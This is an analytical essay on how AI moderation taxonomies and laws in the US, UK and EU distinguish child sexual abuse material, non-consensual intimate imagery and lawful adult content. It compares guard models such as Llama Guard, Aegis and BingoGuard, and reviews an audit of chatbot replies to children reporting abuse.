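# Sexual-content categories in AI moderation: illegal material, harmful material and adult-only material

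## Legality, harm and audience as three separate questions

Content moderation means deciding what a service will host, show or generate. AI companies do much of this with classifiers, programs that score what a user types or uploads, and what the model returns, under headings such as violence, self-harm and sexual content. The list of headings and their definitions is called a taxonomy. Many taxonomies have a single heading for everything sexual, which covers recordings of child sexual abuse, private pictures that someone has posted to humiliate a former partner, and pornography that adults made for other adults.

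Suppose a user uploads a clip to a video-editing service, and the classifier gives it a score of 0.97 for "sexual". The clip shows two people having sex in a bedroom, with no caption. One of them may be seventeen, in which case US federal law treats the file as child pornography and the company has to report it. Or both may be adults, but one never agreed to let anyone else see the clip. Or they may be a couple who sell such clips under their own names, in which case the only remaining question is whether the viewer is old enough to watch. The score is correct in all three cases because the clip is sexual, so a human reviewer can't use it to tell them apart.

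A reviewer needs to know whether the law forbids making, keeping or sharing a file (legality), whether making or sharing it hurts anyone, especially the people it shows (harm), and, if it may circulate at all, which viewers it is suitable for (audience). Legality depends on the country and the age of the people shown, harm largely on whether those people agreed, and audience on the age of the viewer. The reviewer can see none of this in the file, apart from a rough impression of how old someone looks.

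Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual depictions of people under 18, whether recorded or AI-generated. American statutes still use the older term "child pornography". In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) explain that child-protection bodies prefer the word "abuse" because minors cannot consent to sexual activity, so the depiction itself violates their rights. The paper distinguishes CSAM from a wider class of exploitation material, which can include an innocent family photograph that a stranger reposts on a pornographic site.

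Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person, including synthetic ones, that someone made or shared without that person's consent. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, use their own term for synthetic NCII and note that researchers have not agreed on one. Consensual adult material is lawful sexual text or imagery that involves only adults who agreed to it, or only fictional adults.

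### Seven cases

The table puts the three questions to seven pieces of material. The legal answers are for the United States and leave out exceptions.

| Case | Is it unlawful? | Does making or sharing it injure someone? | Who may suitably see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple film themselves having sex, and both agree to post the film on an adult site | No, unless a court finds it obscene | Nobody in the film; whether pornography harms women in general is in dispute | Adults |
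| A former partner posts the same film, and the other person never agreed | Usually yes | Yes, the person who did not agree | Nobody, unless that person consents |
| CSAM that records a real child | Yes | Yes, through the abuse and again through each copy | Nobody outside police and child-protection work |
| A sex-education page | No | No | Children too, though parents disagree about the age |
| A sexual image that a boy of sixteen takes of himself | Often yes | Perhaps not in the taking; sharing it can injure him badly | Nobody |
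| A novel with a sex scene between adults | No | No | Adults; opinions differ about teenagers |
| A synthetic nude of a real adult who did not agree | Publishing it, usually yes; making it, not under the 2025 federal statute | Yes | Nobody, unless that person consents |

The films in the first two rows can be identical, so a better classifier could not tell them apart. They differ in what one of the two people agreed to, which a platform can learn only from a source outside the file, such as the person, a contract or a complaint.

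Other rows have different combinations of answers. The boy's photograph can be a crime although nobody has injured him. The sex-education page and the novel have the same answers on legality and injury and differ only on audience. Congress made publishing images like the synthetic nude a federal crime between April and June 2025, but they had been injuring people well before then. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, victims are disproportionately women and suffer humiliation, harassment, extortion and stalking, and the targets are increasingly private individuals at schools and workplaces.

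A site can police one of these questions carefully and ignore the next. One of the forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied has a section for fake and AI-generated sexual images. Its rules require the person pictured to be at least 18 and to meet one of several tests of fame. The section still consists almost entirely of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

### The grounds of American law

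In the United States, sexual speech is lawful unless it falls into a category that the Supreme Court has excluded from First Amendment protection. The Court's reasons for exclusion differ by category.

Obscenity is the oldest exception still in use. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed that the Constitution does not protect obscene material and replaced its earlier test. According to the case's page on Oyez, an online archive of the Court's cases, a work is obscene under the new test only if it meets three conditions. First, the average person, applying the community's present-day standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest, roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex. Second, the work depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines. Third, the work as a whole lacks serious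 literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The novel in the table has such value, so it is not obscene even if it meets the first two conditions.

Prosecutors in an obscenity case have to show that the work offends, not that it hurt anyone. According to Teaching American History's *Miller v. California*, the Court voted 5–4 to replace a national standard for judging offensiveness with a state and local one. The couple's film might therefore be obscene before a jury in one state and lawful in another.

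Bans on child pornography rest on injury to children rather than on community standards. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a state could ban the distribution of material showing sexual performances by children under 16, even if the material was not obscene. Middle Tennessee State University's *New York v. Ferber* explains that such material loses protection because of its link to the sexual abuse of children. The images are a lasting record of that abuse, and their sale pays for more of it. A legal textbook chapter, *Unprotected Categories*, contrasts this with *Miller*, under which nudity alone does not make photographs of adults obscene, while nude photographs of minors can lead to prosecution.

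In 1996 Congress banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexual conduct, which covered computer-generated pictures and adult actors who look young. The Court struck down the provision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The majority reasoned that *Ferber* rested on what producers did to children, and that a wholly virtual image records no such crime. The Court did not rule on a neighbouring clause covering altered pictures of identifiable children, which involve a real victim.

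Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which narrowed the ban on computer-generated images to those a viewer could not distinguish from images of a real minor. The Act also created a separate offence, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, for obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse, including drawings and cartoons, whether or not the child exists. Obscenity provides much of the justification for that offence, as injury to the child did for the ban in *Ferber*. American law therefore often prohibits generated CSAM on different grounds from recorded CSAM, and neither harm to a recorded child nor offensiveness alone fully explains the ban.

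The leading case on audience is *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968). In 1965 Sam Ginsberg, a Long Island shop owner, sold two "girlie" magazines to a sixteen-year-old boy. Nobody claimed that the magazines were obscene for adults, and selling them to adults was legal. But New York banned selling anyone under 17 material that was obscene by the standard of what is suitable for minors, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. The Court relied on *Ginsberg* in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas law on online age checks.

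### The Take It Down Act

By 2023, forty-eight states had some law against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but bills for a federal criminal law kept failing until Congress passed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which the President signed on 19 May 2025. The Act creates both a crime and a removal duty, which do not cover the same material.

The crime is to knowingly publish, through an online service, an intimate image of an identifiable person. Where the image is authentic and the person an adult, prosecutors have to prove that:

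- the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the image came into being or changed hands;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it, whether psychological, financial or reputational.

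For a "digital forgery", the law requires a lack of consent to publication instead of an expectation of privacy. An image counts as a digital forgery only if a reasonable person, looking at it as a whole, could not tell it from an authentic one. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor.

The U.S. Congress also specified that consent to the making of an image is not consent to its publication, and that sending an image to someone does not give that person consent to publish it. These two rules separate the first row of the table from the second. The commercial-setting condition makes a file's history relevant too. If the couple had already been selling their film, a former partner who reposted it against the other's wishes might commit no offence under this Act.

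The Act has a separate offence for publishing intimate images of minors, which requires an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. This offence excludes images that already count as child pornography or come under section 1466A, which stay under older statutes that carry heavier penalties. The Act therefore keeps CSAM legally separate from NCII. It exempts anyone who publishes an intimate image of himself, but it leaves the child pornography statutes untouched, and those may still apply to the boy of sixteen.

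The removal duty is broader than the crime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the criminal ban took effect at once and platforms had a year to prepare, so the removal duty has applied since May 2026. The person in the image, or someone authorized to act for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty against non-profits as well as companies.

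The Act's removal provisions depend on the absence of consent and have little to do with criminal law. A valid request needs no proof of harm, and the provisions contain no exception for matters of public concern, so a platform may have to remove an image whose publication was no crime. The platform also has little reason to contest a request, because the Act shields it from liability for good-faith removals even if the image turns out to be lawful.

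Whether the duty applies to AI services is less clear. It covers sites and apps that serve the public and primarily provide a forum for user-generated content, and also those that publish NCII as a regular part of their business. A chatbot that returns a picture only to the user who requested it does not obviously fit either description, though an app with a public gallery of its users' images might.

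Early evidence suggests that making synthetic NCII illegal does not quickly make it scarcer or reduce the harm it causes. The House passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and within a week MrDeepfakes, then among the largest sites for synthetic NCII, had shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They used activity in each forum's ordinary pornographic sections to estimate how much synthetic NCII users would have posted without the two events. Actual activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three, with more posts and requests and, in some cases, new contributors. The study cannot separate the effect of the bill from that of the shutdown, which may simply have sent users elsewhere, and its data end before the 48-hour duty began.

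### Britain and the European Union

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 builds the distinction into its structure. One set of duties concerns illegal content, which services must assess and mitigate for all users, and the Act relies here on existing criminal offences. Illegal content includes CSAM and intimate images shared without consent. The basic English offence of sharing such an image has no harm element of the American kind and requires only that the sharer acted without consent and without a reasonable belief in it.

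The other class is content harmful to children. Its top tier covers pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A service that allows pornography must use effective age checks to keep children from encountering it, but need not remove it for adults. The Act defines pornographic content as content that one can reasonably assume was produced solely or principally for sexual arousal. A sex-education page falls outside that definition, and the novel is excluded because the Act exempts text-only content from the pornography class. The Act therefore treats the couple's film, the leaked copy and the sex-education page in three different ways.

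The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) targets AI systems themselves by adding two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the practices that the Act bans outright. Point (ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate CSAM. It has no consent clause because a child's consent could not make the material lawful. The only exception is where national law recognises a right to handle such material, as in police work or in testing whether a system complies with the ban.

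Both prohibitions restrict providers more than those who deploy a system. Providers may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to produce such material. They also may not do so if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. Deployers are barred only from using a system for the purpose of producing the material. A general image model is therefore not unlawful just because it can depict nudity, but its provider must be able to show working safeguards.

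Much nude material falls outside the ban. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, exclude material that shows no identifiable person, cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, and uses to which the person has explicitly consented. The ban covers manipulation of an existing intimate image only where it increases exposure or changes the sexual activity shown. Brightening a leaked photograph or adding a heading to it is therefore outside the ban, although posting it may well break another law.

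The prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). When the bans took effect, the Commission's guidelines on interpreting them were still in draft, with comments open until 8 January 2027.

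American and EU law therefore treat the synthetic nude in the table differently. American federal law applies when the image is published and requires harm or the intent to cause it. The EU ban applies when the image is generated and requires no proof of harm; the recitals treat the material as sexual violence in itself. The two laws also define a realistic fake differently. A lifelike generated picture of a real woman standing naked on the moon probably falls outside the American definition of a digital forgery, because a reasonable viewer would know at once that it was not a photograph. The EU ban covers the same picture, because the European Union has written that realism concerns the face, voice or body, whatever the setting.

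### Do the questions stay apart?

These comparisons suggest an objection to using "illegal" as a category in a global system, since the law differs between countries.

Countries' laws differ even on child sexual abuse material, the category on which they agree most. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues sort depictions of child sexual abuse into authentic, photorealistic, more broadly realistic, and artistic or cartoon-like ones, and report that German law criminalises only some acts involving the artistic kind. English law punishes even possessing certain non-photographic images of children, while American law considers whether such images are obscene. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse lets member states decide whether its offences apply when teenagers above the age of consent make sexual images with mutual consent and keep them for their own private use. China and Indonesia outlaw adult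 pornography that is legal in most of Europe.

Legality therefore depends on where the material is, and a category called "illegal" has to be defined by a particular jurisdiction's law. A company can adopt one strict rule everywhere for CSAM, in which case most of the disagreement is about drawings and teenagers' own images. The variation between places is, if anything, the best evidence that legality is separate from the other questions, since the leaked film's legal status may change when it crosses a border without making the woman in it any better off.

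The feminists Catharine MacKinnon, a legal scholar, and Andrea Dworkin, a writer, argued that pornography injures women even when it is legal and its makers call it consensual. In 1983 they drafted an ordinance for Minneapolis that defined pornography as the graphic, sexually explicit subordination of women in pictures or words, and listed features such as presenting women as enjoying pain or humiliation. The mayor vetoed it, but Indianapolis enacted a version in 1984. In their view, such material expresses contempt for women and also helps make them unequal by teaching men and women what women are for.

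They also distrusted consent as a test. Linda Marchiano, who appeared in *Deep Throat* as Linda Lovelace, said that her husband had forced her to perform by beating and threatening her, while audiences assumed she was willing. This affects the first two rows of the table. If viewers could not see the coercion in one of the best-known pornographic films, then "consensual" is often a presumption about the people on screen, and "no injury" depends on that presumption being correct.

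A federal appeals court struck down the Indianapolis ordinance in *American Booksellers Association v. Hudnut* (1985). Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted the legislature's premise that depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate it. He held that this showed pornography's power as speech, and that a government may not single out one view of women for suppression. The court could accept the harm for the sake of argument and still find the material lawful only because it treated harm and legality as separate questions.

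Liberal critics outside the courts raised further objections. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, no relation to Andrea, wrote in the early 1990s that research had not shown pornography to be a significant cause of sexual crime. He also argued that a state with the power to silence speech because it lowers a group's standing could silence much more than pornography. Nadine Strossen, then president of the American Civil Liberties Union, argued in *Defending Pornography* (1995) that such laws end up hurting women and sexual minorities. She could cite Canada, where the Supreme Court read a harm test into the obscenity law in *R. v. Butler* (1992), and within months police charged a gay and lesbian bookshop in Toronto over a lesbian magazine.

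Neither side wins outright. The liberal case is strongest on what a state may forbid. It is weaker against a company writing its own rules, because the First Amendment does not bind that company, and a firm may decline to produce degrading material without claiming that anyone else should go to prison for producing it. Only part of the feminist case applies to generated material. A story about invented adults has no performer who could have been coerced, so Marchiano's kind of injury does not arise, but the claim about what pornography teaches still applies.

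MacKinnon and Dworkin did not treat all sexual material as one thing. Their ordinance gave separate grounds for a lawsuit to people who were coerced into performing, people who had pornography forced on them, people who were assaulted because of specific pornography, and women who objected to the trade itself. They rejected obscenity law because it policed offence and ignored injury. If they are right, the injury column in the first row changes from "nobody in the film" to "women as a group". That would be a serious change and might justify a stricter policy, but it would not turn the film into CSAM or make the consent of the person in the leaked copy irrelevant.

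The audience question is also unsettled. In *Ginsberg*, the Supreme Court doubted that the harm of such magazines to minors was an accepted scientific fact, but it upheld the statute because the legislature's belief in that harm was not irrational. "Minor" is also a crude category, since it groups an eight-year-old with someone a few weeks short of eighteen. The audience question is partly an injury question, with the viewer as the victim, but it calls for a different remedy. An age check on the leaked film would protect a child who might otherwise come across it, but it wouldn't help the woman it shows.

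The dispute over lawful pornography is about harm, the disagreement between German and English rules on drawings is about legality, and parents' objections to a sex-education page are about audience. The answers are contested, but the questions are separate, so a moderator who has settled one still has to consider the other two.

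## How published safety taxonomies label sexual content

A classifier can assign only the categories in its taxonomy. Several companies and research groups have published their taxonomies, so outsiders can check how far the labels used in working software separate illegal, harmful and adult-only material.

The published definitions are short, often a single sentence. The table below takes most of its wording from *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026), which collects 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks. The table covers eight systems. OpenAI's omni-moderation model, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and the safety filters on Google's Gemini models are services that developers build into their products. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, NVIDIA's Aegis and the academic project WildGuard are guard models, which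 read prompts or outputs and assign them to categories. AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. Evaluators use its taxonomy to decide which responses to mark as unacceptable.

| System | Sexual categories and their definitions | Own label for minors? | Own label for NCII? | Does lawful adult content count as a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | Sexual: language about sexual organs, romantic relationships and sexual acts | No | No | Yes |
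| ShieldGemma | Sexually Explicit Information: references to sexual acts "or other lewd content" | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini safety filters | Sexually explicit: almost the same wording as ShieldGemma | No | No | Yes |
| WildGuard | Sexual Content: no published definition | No | No | Probably, to judge by the name |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | sexual: content "meant to arouse sexual excitement"; sexual/minors: sexual content that includes someone under 18 | Yes, for text only | No | Yes, if its purpose is arousal |
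| NVIDIA Aegis | Sexual: explicit or erotic conversation, or encouragement of sexual activity; Sexual Minor: sexual activity involving a minor, including grooming and trafficking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Sex-Related Crimes: enabling, encouraging or endorsing them; Child Sexual Exploitation: the same, and also containing or describing the sexual abuse of children; Sexual Content: "erotica" | Yes | No | Yes, if it is erotica |
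| MLCommons AILuminate | Sex-Related Crimes; Child Sexual Exploitation; Sexual Content | Yes | No | Only if the evaluator keeps that category switched on |

"Yes" in the last column means that the material triggers a label, not necessarily a ban. OpenAI's moderation model returns labels with scores, and the developer decides how to use them. A separate document, the Model Spec, sets the rules for what OpenAI's own models may write. Llama Guard outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe", and adds a category if the result is "unsafe". Developers can change the list of categories in the prompt without retraining the model.

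### One label for everything

Azure AI Content Safety has four categories: hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. Read literally, Microsoft's definition of sexual content covers a biology textbook and a wedding speech. Azure also grades severity, so neither has to cause a problem. But Egal and Taskin report that Microsoft lists child exploitation, child abuse and child grooming under the same heading. The category could therefore include all seven cases in the previous section's table.

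Google's definitions for ShieldGemma and Gemini depend on what a text mentions. A sex-education page that explains intercourse refers to sexual acts, so it meets the definition just as pornography does. Google's developer documentation for Gemini also describes a separate block on content that endangers children. Developers can loosen the filter for sexually explicit material, but they cannot adjust this block. A published taxonomy can therefore understate how many distinctions a company makes. Developers download and run ShieldGemma themselves, and anyone who wants a second layer of filtering has to build it.

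WildGuard is harder to assess because, according to Egal and Taskin, its developers published names and example counts for its 13 categories but no definitions. Its only sexual category is "Sexual Content", and abuse of a child might equally fall under "Illegal Activities".

Meta's first Llama Guard also had a single sexual label. *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks through Chain of Thought* (2024) lists its six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The sexual content category covered both child sexual abuse and erotica.

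*Llama Guard* (2023) reports that its model, without training on OpenAI's public moderation dataset, performed nearly as well on it as OpenAI's own moderation tool, which had been trained on similar data. The dataset labels sexual content involving minors separately, but Llama Guard could still get a good overall result without any way to label such content.

### A separate label for minors

In *AEGIS*, NVIDIA researchers Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) objected that Llama Guard did not separate sexual content from sexual content involving minors, and counted some of the distinctions it lacked among critical safety risks. They conceded that broad categories may be easier for a model to predict, but argued that customers need finer ones and that moderators can make better-informed decisions with them.

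In their own tests of the original Llama Guard on OpenAI's dataset, they had to count every text about child sexual abuse as "Sexual", because the model had no separate label for it.

Aegis has a separate category for minors, which is broader than CSAM. It covers encouraging a minor to engage in sexual acts, exchanging sexual media, planning to meet, and sharing private information with a minor for sexual purposes. It also covers sexual references when a participant in the conversation, or the person being discussed, is a minor. Annotators could infer age from an explicit number or from indirect signs such as mentions of school or parents. The exception is narrow and allows information about sex education "for use in schools", wording that does not clearly cover a fifteen-year-old who asks a chatbot about contraception for herself.

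Moving sexual content involving minors into its own category leaves all other sexual content together in the general one. NVIDIA's "Sexual" label explicitly includes illegal sexual activity, so a text that encourages incest between adults gets the same label as an ordinary love scene.

The new label also had few examples. Ghosh and colleagues collected about 26,500 exchanges between people and a language model, with at least three annotations for each. The dataset has 1,204 instances of "Sexual" and 66 of "Sexual Minor". They trained their guard models on 11,000 examples, less than half of the collection. Listing a category in the documentation is therefore weak evidence that the model can apply it reliably.

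OpenAI makes "sexual/minors" a subcategory of "sexual", and its dataset allows several labels on one text. Ghosh and colleagues used two separate categories at the same level and told annotators to apply as few labels per text as they could. A count of "sexual" texts can therefore include abuse of minors under OpenAI's scheme but largely exclude it under the other, which makes the raw totals hard to compare.

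OpenAI's general label is narrower than Google's because it depends on the purpose of the content. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) quotes a fuller version of the definition, which adds the promotion of sexual services and exempts sex education and wellness, so the label doesn't cover the sex-education page. The novel is harder to classify because a moderator has to decide whether the author meant the scene to arouse anyone.

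According to OpenAI's documentation, its moderation model applies the sexual/minors label only to text. The only sexual label it can give images is the general one. OpenAI therefore separates sexual content involving minors from adult content in text, but like Azure it has a single sexual label for images, although recorded abuse consists of images and video.

### Crime, exploitation and erotica

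Llama Guard 3 and 4 share a list of 14 categories, three of them sexual. The three definitions differ in more than their subject.

"Sex-Related Crimes" applies to responses that enable, encourage or endorse a crime, but not to those that merely describe one, such as a court report of a rape. "Child Sexual Exploitation" includes responses that contain or describe abuse. The difference is justified because a sexualised description of a child can itself be prohibited material. Taken literally, though, the wording also covers a news report about a conviction or a passage from a survivor's memoir. "Sexual Content" applies to responses that contain erotica, whether or not they are harmful or illegal.

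All twelve of AILuminate's categories appear in Llama Guard's list, which adds one for elections and one for the abuse of code interpreters. The lists overlap because Meta aligned later versions of Llama Guard with the MLCommons taxonomy. MLCommons set up its AI safety working group at the end of 2023, around the time the first Llama Guard appeared. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presented a preliminary benchmark with 13 hazard categories and tests for seven of them. Brian Fuller and Davide Testuggine of Meta co-wrote both that paper and the original Llama Guard paper. The working group thanks a specialist from Thorn, an organisation that fights child sexual abuse, for feedback.

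The working group was already drafting its taxonomy when Ghosh and colleagues published, so the two efforts probably ran in parallel. The dates don't support the idea that NVIDIA's criticism prompted Meta to change course.

*AILuminate* (2025) adds a difference in status between its sexual categories. It sorts hazards into physical, nonphysical and contextual ones. The physical and nonphysical hazards form a minimum standard. Contextual hazards can be harmful in some settings but not others, and assessors may leave them out. Only sexual content and specialised advice (such as medical or legal guidance) are contextual. The paper states that the ability to generate sexual content may be a desired feature.

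By elimination, child sexual exploitation and sex-related crimes belong to the minimum, and an evaluator cannot drop them just because a product serves adults. Of the eight taxonomies in the table, this one comes closest to separating a prohibited tier, closed to everyone, from an age-gated tier, open to adults, but it has no rule about who may see what. The preliminary 2024 version assumed that the user was an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. AILuminate is also a testing standard, and its taxonomy classifies hazardous responses but is not presented as a measure of actual harm.

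Even with three labels, it is unclear where borderline material belongs. "Sex-Related Crimes" has the same problem as the "illegal" category discussed in the previous section, because countries disagree about what is a crime. A response that helps an adult sex worker write an advertisement might enable a crime in one country and help a licensed business in another, and the label does not specify the country.

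### Consent is missing from the labels

None of the eight systems has a label for NCII. Llama Guard's definitions show which of its categories might cover such material. An example is a realistic nude that an image model makes from a colleague's photograph at a user's request.

"Sex-Related Crimes" may not cover a synthetic nude of a real person, because American federal law punishes publishing such an image but not creating it. "Privacy" covers sensitive, nonpublic personal information, but a moderator could argue that the image discloses none because the body is invented. The remaining category, "Sexual Content", is for lawful erotica, and AILuminate's users may switch it off. An image service that used the same scheme and dropped this category because its customers were adults could lose its only reliable label for synthetic nudes of real people.

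Yu and colleagues reproduce the categories of BeaverTails-V, a dataset of paired texts and images. Two of them separate, almost exactly, what a policy might allow for adults from what it would ban for everyone. "Pornographic Content" covers nudity and sexual acts intended to stimulate, which the definition describes as often restricted to adults. "Sexual Crimes" covers illegal or non-consensual activity, and its two examples are depictions involving minors and intimate content shared without consent. This second category merges CSAM with NCII, although they call for different responses. The company may have to report CSAM to the authorities, while for NCII it needs to hear from the person shown.

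Among the 174 categories that Egal and Taskin collected, one definition names image-based sexual abuse directly. It comes from CAREBench, a benchmark for risks to children, and covers requests related to such abuse, including the use of AI to manipulate real photographs. Because the definition applies to requests, it partly avoids the problem with the two identical films, where nothing in the file shows whether the people agreed. A request to undress a named classmate, for example, provides a good deal of evidence about consent before any image exists.

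### Severity scales and parent categories

A taxonomy can have several sexual labels and still merge different kinds of material, through the way it grades them or groups them.

Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) built *BingoGuard*, a guard model that labels content as safe or unsafe and rates its severity. They argue that a safe-or-unsafe label alone is too crude because platforms have different users and rules. Level 0 is safe, and levels 1 to 4 run from low to extreme risk. Each of eleven topics, two of them sexual, has its own description of the levels.

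| Level | Sexual content | Sex-related crime |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low risk | Sexual-health education, statistics, romance without explicit detail | Laws against sexual crimes, news and statistics without graphic detail |
| 2, risk | Books or films with brief, non-explicit nudity; personal accounts of sexual problems or trauma | General information with some graphic detail and no endorsement |
| 3, high risk | Soft-core descriptions, sexual fantasies, advertisements for condoms and sex toys | Instructions for harassment, assault or rape; graphic but objective news reports |
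| 4, extreme risk | Hard-core descriptions, sexual enslavement, bestiality, incest | Sexual abuse of children, graphic and approving accounts of rape, promotion of prostitution or trafficking |

In the column for sexual content, the level rises mainly with explicitness. A detailed hard-core scene between two willing adults reaches level 4, the same level as enslavement. An advertisement for condoms is at level 3, where the neighbouring column places instructions for rape. A survivor's account of her trauma and how she coped with it is at level 2, above a dry set of statistics. Sex education starts at level 1, which is already above the level that counts as safe.

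Yin and colleagues assign levels within separate topics, and a platform can set a different limit for each topic. It can therefore treat a condom advertisement differently from instructions for rape, even though both are level 3. However, the taxonomy describes each level with the same phrase in every topic, which suggests that levels are comparable across topics. Level 3 always "poses a high risk of harm to users".

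The words "to users" explain a good deal. The scale measures what a text might do to the person reading it, and the person it depicts hardly comes into it. Yin and colleagues built the levels from seven considerations:

- whether the intention is educational or malicious
- whether the text discusses, instructs or endorses
- whether it targets individuals or groups
- how much the harm depends on context
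- whether it states facts or opinions
- whether it warns against the behaviour or supports it
- how graphic it is

The list includes neither age nor consent. Children appear only as an example at the top level of the crime scale, alongside prostitution, which is legal in some countries. A platform for adults that accepts hard-core writing must set its sexual-content limit at level 4, which leaves no higher level for excluding enslavement or bestiality.

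ProGuard, a model built by Yu and colleagues, checks text and images against 11 broad categories, which divide into 28 narrower ones. The broad category "Sexual Exposure" has two subcategories, "Inappropriate Exposure of Minors" and "Exposure of Sexual Organs", so it includes both a sexualised picture of a child and an adult's nude self-portrait.

The two remain distinct at the lower level, so a service that reads the subcategory can still tell them apart. But Yu and colleagues trained the model to work at either level. In a random share of the training examples, the instructions contained only the broad categories, and "Sexual Exposure" was the correct answer for both kinds of picture. They also removed some categories from the instructions and rewarded the model for guessing a suitable name. The list of acceptable synonyms for "Sexual Exposure" includes "Pornographic or Lewd Material".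 When the model was working only with broad categories, a guess close to that phrase would earn the reward even if the sample came from the subcategory for minors.

ProGuard also puts a third kind of sexual material, "Sexual Suggestive Content", in a separate category called "Malicious Deception & Suggestion", with fraud and psychological manipulation. A flirtatious photograph is therefore grouped with scams rather than with explicit nudity, which is grouped with the exploitation of children. Unlike ProGuard, LlavaGuard, another guard for images, has separate labels for sexual content and nudity, according to Yu and colleagues. This lets a moderator label a nude image without classifying it as sexual.

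ProGuard's grouping makes some sense for a system that analyzes pixels, because the images all show exposed skin. But it is a poor guide to what should happen next. The broad category describes material that "may violate privacy or legal boundaries", which doesn't specify whether the material is legal or consensual.

### Abuse as content, and abuse that a child reports

Egal and Taskin collected the definitions to find out whether any safety taxonomy has a category for a child who tells a chatbot that someone is hurting her.

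They recorded whether each of the 174 definitions describes the model's output, the user's intention or the user's own situation. If a definition described the user's situation, they also recorded the source of the harm. They excluded 30 categories, including all 13 of WildGuard's, because the definitions were missing or too vague. Of the other 144, 104 describe output, 25 describe intention, and 15 describe the user's situation or the effect on the user.

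Those 15 categories are the only ones that might cover an abused child, but none covers harm that another person inflicts on the user. Ten concern harm that the AI system itself might do, such as making a teenager emotionally dependent on it. One, from OpenAI, concerns users who intend to harm themselves, two concern users who give away personal information, and two leave the source of harm open.

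The 17 taxonomies repeatedly list child abuse, always as something that a model must not produce or a user must not seek. Llama Guard lists it among violent crimes that a response must not enable, and Azure lists it under sexual content. KORA, a benchmark that more than 30 child-safety experts helped to develop, has a category called "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability", but it too restricts what the model may say about such homes.

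Some of the coding is open to challenge. The Aegis self-harm category covers confessions of self-harm and the intention to commit it, but Egal and Taskin filed it under output. They write that OpenAI's self-harm category is the only point at which a working classifier considers the user's own safety. A stricter reading would raise the count of 15 by at least one but would not change their main finding, because self-harm is still something users do to themselves.

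Aegis's "Sexual Minor" label also covers both reports of child sexual abuse and requests for help committing it. If a thirteen-year-old writes that a relative is sexually abusing her, her message fits the label because it contains a sexual reference and a participant who is a minor. An adult who asks for help with grooming a child gets the same label. The policy that Ghosh and colleagues used for training even lists discussion of child abuse among the things a conversation should not contain. OpenAI's wording handles the girl's message better, at least on paper, because a plain account of abuse is not meant to arouse anyone and so should not count as sexual content.

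Egal and Taskin tested how products behave without such a category. In August 2026 they ran five short conversations, written in a child's voice, on six consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They scored the replies from 0, for no acknowledgement, to 3, for an open, non-leading question of the kind recommended by specialists in interviewing children. None of the 30 replies scored 3. In one conversation, a child said that a friend's father pulled her hair, and asked how to keep it secret. All six chatbots recognised the harm and suggested getting help from an adult. When a child mentioned trouble at home in passing during homework, most chatbots briefly expressed sympathy and went back to the homework.

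The test was small, and its two authors scored the invented conversations themselves. Their six initial disagreements were all about the conversation about the friend, where the chatbots did best. None of the five conversations mentions sexual abuse, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a chatbot, or a filter with a label for minors, would respond to a child who reported such abuse.

Egal and Taskin do not propose a detector, and their reasons apply to any new label of this kind. Children often complain about their parents, so a sensitive classifier would flag thousands of ordinary grievances and send some of those families to child-protection services that already receive too many referrals. It would also have to inspect children's private writing, which is hard to reconcile with laws on children's data. The classifiers in the audit produce flags meant to block, filter or refuse,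 which is the wrong response to a child asking for help. Notifying a parent is not safe either, since the parent may be the abuser.

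## What a merged category does to scores, thresholds and enforcement

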